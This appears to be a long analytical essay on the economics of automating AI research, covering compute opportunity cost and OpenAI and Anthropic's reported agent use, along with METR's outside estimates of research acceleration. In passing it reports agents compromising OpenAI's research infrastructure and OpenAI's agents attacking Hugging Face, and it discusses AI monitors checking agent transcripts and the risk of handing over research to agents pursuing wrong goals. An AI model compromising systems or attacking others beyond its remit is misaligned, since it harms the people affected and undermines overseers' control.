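In an invented example, customers fill all of a lab's serving chips for eight hours a day and 60% of them for the other sixteen. This leaves 40% × 16/24, or about 27% of capacity, idle. Agents can use this nearly free compute if they can work through the night without guidance. An agent that needs a researcher's help every hour has to run during the working day, when many customers are also at work.

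At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, agents would soon fill the quiet hours. If they began by using 3% of capacity and their use doubled every month, they would take up the whole 27% in a little over three months. After that, the lab could run more agents only by serving fewer customers or cutting something else. The lab could also sell the quiet hours at a discount to customers who don't mind waiting, which would give outsiders cheap compute too. Idle chips could stop being cheap once people see a use for them, as waste oil did at Woolwich.

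A slump in demand could leave much more compute idle. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at about $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many left, Anthropic would still have to pay for chips it could not fill, and its researchers could use them for little more than the price of the electricity. Cheap compute might then speed up the automation of research. But other labs would probably have idle chips too, and would cut list prices to compete for the remaining customers.

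### What OpenAI did with its chips in August 2026

OpenAI has published an account of an incident that helps show how quickly a lab can put research compute to another use. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It soon restored the service with tighter restrictions. The compute used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted.

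On 7 August OpenAI restricted researchers to running its Astra model in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

These percentages make it possible to work out how large the change was overall. If *A* is the Astra-class allocation before the restriction and *B* the allocation to other models, then

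0.172 × *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. After the restriction they had about a tenth, but the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible", which seems right within research. Collieries could not find another use for slack in a week. But researchers on other OpenAI projects wanted the chips that Astra gave up, so those chips had an opportunity cost even before anyone thought of selling them.

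The data are weaker evidence of how valuable those other projects were. Researchers had given Astra the chips first, presumably because they expected more from it. Some of the replacement experiments may have been worth much less, and allocating chips to a project doesn't guarantee good results. The figures also cover only one week of reinforcement learning at one company. List price would be the right measure of internal cost if chips moved from researchers to customers, but the figures don't show that happening. Such a move would probably be harder than moving chips between experiments, because chips set up for experiments may need changes before they can serve the public.

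### Agents and experiments compete for chips

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research, meaning that the available compute limits how fast research can progress. It expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026. Agents may have helped by writing code faster, although OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025.

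An agent that helps a researcher design more experiments increases demand for the chips it runs on. If the lab has a fixed number of chips, it must eventually choose between more agents and more experiments. Running another agent then means giving up an experiment, even if no customer is waiting to use the chips.

This also weakens the lab's advantage over outsiders, because the discount applies mostly to tokens. An outside company can run experiments on rented chips without buying another lab's model output for that part of the work. Suppose an agent uses $100 of tokens at list price to prepare an experiment that takes $1,000 of chip time. With a 50% margin on tokens and the same rent for chips, the task costs the lab $1,050 and the outsider $1,100, a difference of about 5%. Large labs may pay less rent because they buy in bulk, which would widen the gap, but the token discount matters little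 when experiments make up most of the bill.

Customer service takes tokens and no experiments, so judged by the discount alone, a lab should automate that before its research.

### Do the owners of chips lead?

If the price of compute decided who automated first, companies that own chips should be ahead of those that rent them. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. Amazon and Microsoft own large numbers of chips and rent them to others. Anthropic, by contrast, depends heavily on suppliers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

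There is little sign that Anthropic is behind Google and Amazon in automating AI research, although the price theory predicts that it should be, because the price it pays for compute includes its suppliers' profits. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI, which also rents most of its compute, reports some of the heaviest agent use of any company. This is weak evidence against the price theory, because Google and Amazon could be using agents just as heavily without publishing comparable figures. Cheap chips are also not enough, since Amazon is a large supplier of compute but is not on Epoch AI's list of the largest frontier labs.

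The supply agreements are better evidence. Google and SpaceX both own frontier labs that could use more compute for research, but both agreed to let a direct competitor use some of their chips. At least for that share, they evidently thought the outside payment was worth more than the work their own researchers would have done. Google also owns part of Anthropic, which gives it another reason to help, but SpaceX's decision is harder to explain that way.

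Opportunity cost easily explains this. An hour on a TPU costs Google little to provide, but if Anthropic would rent that hour, Google gives up the rent by using it for its own model, Gemini. Owning the chip makes Google richer but doesn't make the hour cheaper to use. A theory based on opportunity cost therefore doesn't predict that either chip owners or labs will automate first.

### Access that outsiders can't buy

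Labs can use new models before anyone else, an advantage that can be mistaken for cheap compute. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's researchers were experimenting with models that the company was still training for release. Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, distinguishes this early access from the large budgets that let a lab run models at scale.

In the break-even formula, a model that isn't for sale has an infinite price outside the lab, and no wage is high enough to offset that. Customers who can buy the model at list price can still use it for sufficiently valuable work. Even a short delay before release could therefore matter more than a large discount if the new model can do research tasks that older ones can't.

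Releasing a model doesn't always end the lab's advantage. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but limits outsiders' use of it for frontier AI research. A bank can pay list price and use the model to write software, while a rival AI developer may be unable to use it for the work it most wants to automate. Such limits concentrate automated AI research inside the labs that own the best models. They don't slow automation at the bank, so they affect who automates AI research more than whether it is automated before other work.

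Changing access would have different effects from changing price. Under the access explanation, outside researchers would quickly start using Fable 5 more if Anthropic removed the limits and kept its prices the same. Under the price explanation, ordinary business use would rise if Anthropic halved its prices and kept the limits, but there would be little reason to expect much change in frontier research elsewhere.

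### Which way prices are going

In *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that better models will drive up the price of compute because they will do more valuable work on the same chips. If an agent can do $3 worth of work in an hour on a chip, nobody will pay more than $3 to rent the chip for that hour. If a better model can do $30 worth of work in the same hour and manufacturers can't make enough new chips, customers will bid the rent up towards $30. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term compute is an early sign that supply can fall behind demand, though one quarter at one company is weak evidence for a tenfold rise.

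When market rents rise, using a chip for research can become more expensive even for a lab with a long contract at the old rent. If the lab pays $2 an hour and the market rent rises to $20, its accounts will still show $2. But if it could rent the chip to someone else for $20, using it for research costs $20. Similarly, when a family's house rises in value, living there becomes more expensive even though the mortgage payment hasn't changed. The contract does help a lab that is short of cash or isn't allowed to sublet.

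Better software can offset higher chip rents by reducing the chip time a task needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has been falling five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. These findings are compatible with Patel's forecast, which is about the price of an hour on a chip rather than the price of a result. If rents rose tenfold over three years while the chip time needed for a task fell fivefold each year, the task would end up 12.5 times cheaper (5³ ÷ 10).

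The speed of this decline limits how much of a lead a discount can give. If the price of a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, the time it takes list prices to fall to what the lab pays today is

12 × ln(1/(1 − *m*)) / ln(*r*) months.

At a 52% margin, prices fall to the lab's current cost in about 4 months if they drop tenfold a year and 5½ months if they drop fivefold. At an 85% margin, this takes 10 to 14 months. Actual bills can fall just as quickly. ITPro cites an index on which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. That is a drop of about half in three months, which is what a lab with a 50% margin would save by paying cost. However, the lab gets cheaper and better models in the meantime, so an outsider who pays what the lab paid last year is still using last year's abilities.

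Spending can keep rising while prices fall, because people use more tokens and move to better models. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has required more expensive models. If Patel is right and rents rise faster than software cuts costs, users will have to drop the agents that do the least valuable work. At October's usage, the price of tokens could rise two and a half times before a researcher's daily bill matched OpenAI's average stock pay. The same usage already costs far more than a median developer's pay. Expensive compute would therefore favour AI research over most other work, even if the labs had no discount, because researchers' time is so valuable.

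## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about AI in their own research

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Their use of AI is growing fast, mostly for work that people have already specified. The figures are also relevant to the price explanation, because different departments of one company presumably pay about the same for compute.

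### Six phases and six levels

Both companies use classifications from Epoch AI. According to the website Envisioning, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI introduced the classification of research tasks in June 2026. They modelled it on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations by the tasks each involves. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs AI might affect, but Epoch AI considers it much too broad for classifying research tasks. The first task listed for the closest occupation, computer and information research scientist, is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything a researcher does.

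Epoch AI divides the work into six phases:

| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, how models perform in use, other people's research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

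A separate scale of automation levels, from AL0 to AL5, grades how much of a task AI does. The descriptions of the levels here combine those in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), with those in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
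| AL1 and AL2 | People, with some help from AI |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large pieces under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise |
| AL5 | AI alone |

At AL3, a researcher might ask an agent for the code to run an experiment, look at the code, and then ask for a chart of the results. At AL4, the researcher would describe the experiment and come back when it was finished.

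### Agent time at OpenAI

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so the agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents launch to do part of a job. Pistillo and colleagues take a ratio of 5.7 from a second report that OpenAI published in November.

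Agents' running time doesn't measure how much of the work they do, so a ratio of 5.7 does not mean that they do 85% of it (5.7 ÷ 6.7). An agent can write in minutes what would take a person all day, or it can run all night and produce nothing useful. If a researcher sets ten agents to work on the same bug and keeps the best answer, the fix uses ten times as much agent time. People are more likely to do this when compute is cheap, so comparing running times would exaggerate a lab's lead over an employer that pays list price.

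OpenAI also sorted the tokens its coding agents used into Epoch AI's phases. Token use grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the tokens. But tokens are a poor measure of decisions, because cancelling a training run can take one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore look small in this count even if agents did a lot of it.

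Changes in researchers' behavior are more convincing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they had not moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents that ran for hours without achieving anything would not have reduced the demand for human help.

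### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimates how often agents finish a task without anyone intervening. The November estimates, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), group tasks by how long a person would need:

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

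In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. They still failed or needed help on most tasks in both groups.

For the September report, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines a work session and decides whether the task succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and left out those the classifier marked as uncertain. It also dropped any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI changed the method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports may not match.

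Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier could settle only 50 of 100 tasks and judged 23 of those to be successes. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they had learned not to give agents the tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would have risen even if the agents were no better. If they had instead started giving agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

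Success varied just as much between kinds of AI research work, even though the same company pays for the compute. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

The gap between these two tasks is large enough to matter as much as a discount on compute. If every attempt costs the same, failures are obvious and each new attempt has the same chance of working, then

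expected attempts per success = 1 / success rate.

That is about 1.3 attempts for monitoring and 4 for serving code, so a success in serving code takes 3.2 times as much compute as one in monitoring. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, outsiders pay between 1.7 and 6.7 times what tokens cost a lab. An outside firm paying list price could therefore automate monitoring for about the same compute cost per success as a lab automating serving code at a third of list price. The real gap between the two tasks is probably wider, because an agent that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way, and somebody has to notice the failure.

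Agents do badly at writing code for serving models, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI takes over programming first. Engineers can usually test such code, but it also has to be fast and reliable on many chips, which may explain the poor results. Agents may also have received harder tasks in this area than in monitoring.

### How much of the work AI leads at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute. To measure the first, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Anthropic's model, Claude, investigated how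 staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each kind an automation level.

By August AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so AI and people were collaborating at AL3 on at least 64% of it.

The jump from under 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts as AI-led only once it moves from AL3 to AL4. If agents could already do nearly all the work in many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large number of those tasks to AL4 at about the same time. The share could rise very quickly again for the same reason, since most of the work is now at AL3.

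Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. This figure is a total, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's ratio, which is per person. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic estimate, that Claude sessions are waiting for a person to respond around 80% of the time. If that applied to these agents, only about 6,000 would be working at any moment. Cheaper compute would not shorten the waits, because a waiting agent generates no tokens. Agents would wait less if they got more human attention or needed it less often.

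Programming is further along. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude wrote a few percent of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Pistillo and colleagues give more than 90% for November. This measure will soon stop being useful, because it can't go much higher however good the agents become.

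Some of this code would not exist without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. Because the agent replaced no one, *w* in the adoption condition *qp* + *k* + *s* < *w* should here be the value of the fixes, which was evidently less than four years of an engineer's pay.

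Cheap compute should make many jobs like this worth doing. A colliery with a heap of waste coal could afford to pump water that was not worth the cost of lifting with horses, and a lab with cheap tokens can afford repairs that were never worth an engineer's time. But this example saved so much labour that the repairs might have been worth making even at list price. In an essay about its business, OpenAI similarly tells customers that they can now fix processes that used to take too much of a specialist's time.

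Agents do best when someone else has set an exact goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. An agent can measure the speed of each version itself, so it can keep trying without asking anyone for feedback.

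### Researchers compared with other departments

OpenAI reported in September that use of coding agents was growing faster among its researchers than in its other teams. Since *p* in the adoption condition is the same for every department, something else must explain the difference, such as researchers' higher pay, work that is easier to check, or earlier access to new models.

The comparison has weaknesses. It measures growth in use, not the level of use, and OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, which left a lot of room to grow. Coding agents also suit programmers better than they suit lawyers, who may do more of their work with other AI tools. And if OpenAI gives researchers priority when chips are scarce, departments might not face quite the same price.

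Cheap compute could also lead a lab to automate one department and not another, even if both pay the same price for it. Suppose a unit of compute costs a lab $1 and an outside firm $4. If automating research tasks breaks even at $2 a unit and automating legal tasks at 50 cents, the lab will automate its research and leave its legal work to people. Without the discount, it would automate neither.

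A better test would compare each department with people who do the same job elsewhere. These shares of tasks done by AI are invented:

| Occupation | Outside firms | Lab, if the whole company is ahead | Lab, if only technical staff are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Customer support | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Legal work | 20% | 40% | 20% |

If cheap compute helps with many kinds of work, it would produce the pattern in the third column, but so would a workforce that likes AI. In the last column, the lab's lawyers and support staff have the discount but are no further ahead than anyone else. The nature of technical work, competition between labs or researchers' familiarity with the models would then be a more likely explanation than cheap compute.

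Neither company seems to have published the figures needed to fill in such a table. The closest are SmarterX's output figures for OpenAI, which show large gains for legal staff and even larger gains for researchers. The gain for legal staff fits the price explanation, but the figures don't show how much faster these departments changed than law firms or software companies did over the same year. Anthropic's automation index covers only AI research, so it doesn't allow a comparison between departments there.

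A more informative result from OpenAI's staff survey is that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their frontier coding agents. The team would then run fewer experiments, so the answer is a rough measure of how much research they would trade for agents. If agents use less than 30% of the team's compute, the researchers would want them even if all of that compute came out of their own experiments. This suggests that agents would be worth running at their full opportunity cost, without a discount. The question was hypothetical, though, and researchers who rely on agents every day might overestimate how much they would miss them.

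### What people still do

Agents at both companies mostly carry out research that people have chosen. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that people are "still central to AI development". Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff and safety committees still approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Anthropic says people's advantage is research taste, which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

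In an Anthropic experiment, people chose a research problem and decided how to score it, and a group of Claude agents proposed and tested their own ideas. The problem was whether a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, but the method did not work as well on full-scale models.

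The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two researchers who each earned $6,000 a day, OpenAI's average stock pay, would cost about $60,000 for a five-day week, while two developers on the median salary for American developers would cost about $5,300. The agents were cheaper than the lab's own researchers but more than three times as expensive as ordinary developers, who would probably not have made as much progress. Researchers' pay is high enough to make the agents a good bargain for a lab, even if $18,000 is the full list price.

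Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. The models would presumably have done better less often on typical decisions, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong.

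People also help agents that get stuck. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each intervention adds to the cost of supervision, *s*.

Both companies are reducing the amount of checking people have to do by having AI check AI's work. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. An automated reviewer also looks at proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Labs can automate much faster if they accept checks like these, whatever they pay for compute. Pistillo and colleagues worry that people could hand over control of research this way without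 realising that the agents were pursuing the wrong goals.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It believes it has already met its earlier goal, which was to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Such an intern can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system can meet that description even if it completes only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, because an intern can ask for help. The 2028 system is also supposed to work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach its target without handing research over completely. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the companies' plans more strongly, as a complete handover in 2027 or 2028, after which no person would direct, review or approve the work.

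### Companies measuring themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to measure and when to publish it, and both sell the agents they are measuring. OpenAI repeated its ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays in the business essay, where it also explains how customers can spend more as they get more value from its models. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases of this kind. Anthropic's 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026 is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic grouped tasks differently and Claude decided which sessions had succeeded.

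The companies may not always want to exaggerate, because large figures can attract regulators and rivals as well as customers and investors. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's September report came after its agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI a reason to look open about its research. Both companies publish warnings about their own numbers. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

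More use of AI does not necessarily mean more research progress. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's November charts as showing that token use by coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The experiments may have become larger or better, or there may not have been enough chips to run more of them.

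Google DeepMind does not seem to have published comparable figures, although in 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected that AI could do a researcher's job within a few years. This is a serious gap in the evidence on the price explanation, because Google makes its own chips and is the natural comparison for labs that rent theirs.

Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations check its measurements from inside the company. One evaluator, METR, has already estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

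## Outside measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has been trying since 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up the people who use it, first with individual programmers and then inside Anthropic.

In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source software they already knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of tasks. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is an outdated guide to what AI can do, because it used models from early 2025 and some developers had little practice with them. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

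METR (2026) later surveyed people about the effect of AI tools on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Some of the extra speed probably goes into tasks people would otherwise have skipped. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the developers in the trial. The survey covered different people doing different work, which may explain the discrepancy, but METR also doubted the answers, partly because its own staff gave comparatively low ones.

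### Work that AI does not speed up

Even an accurate figure for one person's speed would not give the speed of a whole lab, because some of the work takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, describes the limit:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and *k* is how many times faster that work becomes. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, so the lab goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did that half instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so the lab could at most double its speed.

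| Share of work AI speeds up | That work goes 3 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20 |

In AI research, the slow part might be training runs, queues for chips or people deciding what to try next. The table also shows how progress could speed up suddenly near the end of automation. If agents work 12 times as fast as people, raising their share of the work from 80% to 95% doubles the lab's speed.

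Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of the tasks that have become faster. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The extra experiments have some value, though presumably less than the ones people would have run anyway.

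### What eight times as much code is worth

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to allow for this when he analysed the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff each add per day. He asked how much more research that implies, using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code<sup>*a*</sup> × other work<sup>1−*a*</sup>.

If researchers used to spend half their time on code, *a* is 0.5. If AI helps with nothing else, the amount of other work stays the same and output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

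The formula assumes that code can partly substitute for other work. Kwa also tried assuming that it can hardly substitute at all, and that it can substitute almost perfectly. In the first case, researchers would move their time from coding to other work, and could only have produced as much code as they did if AI made coding at least 23 times as fast. In the second, they would code nearly all day, so a much smaller coding speedup would account for the same amount of code. The estimated gain in research was close to 2.8 in both cases.

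The strictest version of Amdahl's law doesn't fit these figures. Suppose each unit of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each used to take half of researchers' time. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much, so either the other work limits how much code they can use less strictly than this, or a lot of the code is useless.

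Some of the eightfold increase in code is probably due to AI writing wordier code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a research gain of about 2.1 times. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half the code might have very little value. Those figures imply a real increase in code of about 2.7 times and a research gain of only 1.6 times. Kwa's own best guess for the research gain is around 2.5 times.

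This is a gain in what researchers get done, and the models themselves improve more slowly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough way to convert one into the other:

speed of research = labour speed-up<sup>0.55</sup> × growth in experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

It also assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest. With no extra compute for experiments, researchers who are 2.5 times as fast speed up research by 2.5<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.65. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 1.65 + 1/3, or about 1.4 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to be 5.3 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With Kwa's figure of 2.5, that range would make overall progress between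 1.2 and 1.6 times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic started instead with how quickly the models were improving. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

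METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

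The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, so it can compare models that were tested on different ones. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast.

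The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, change the estimate by more:

| Measure | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
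| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case part of its acceleration was catching up and 1.4 is more accurate. Or rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their old scores too high and 1.4 too low.

The shape of the increase is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The newer internal models make a lasting change more likely, and they raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an Anthropic document on an earlier model. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits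 a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

AI progress can nearly double in speed without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs started to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Agents could do far less of a lab's work then, so a new way of training models more plausibly explains the change. The timing of the 2025–2026 acceleration is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it.

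### Separating AI from compute and hiring

A model's abilities depend on how much compute went into training it and how efficiently the lab used that compute. To find AI's contribution, METR had to rule out the possibility that training runs had started to grow faster, and then decide how much of the remaining improvement came from AI rather than people.

Redwood Research's split can illustrate the first step. If bigger training runs provided 5 of the earlier 15 points a year, research provided the other 10. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, it still provides 5 of the current 29 points a year, so research provides 24, or 2.4 times as much as before. If training compute started growing faster, some of those 24 points could have come from compute instead.

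METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, because METR had Anthropic's records of training compute, and compute is much easier to measure than the value of an idea. However, outsiders cannot check the claim. It also does not rule out other uses of compute as a cause, since extra chips for experiments or for running agents would speed up research without making training runs grow faster.

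The second step is much less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

The public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit were also redacted. The 80% figure is therefore the opinion of people who saw good evidence, but outsiders can't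 check how well that evidence supports it.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers:

1. Research is only part of AI progress, so to double the total, research has to produce improvements about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
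3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after months at the new pace the figure has to be higher still, perhaps 10 times.

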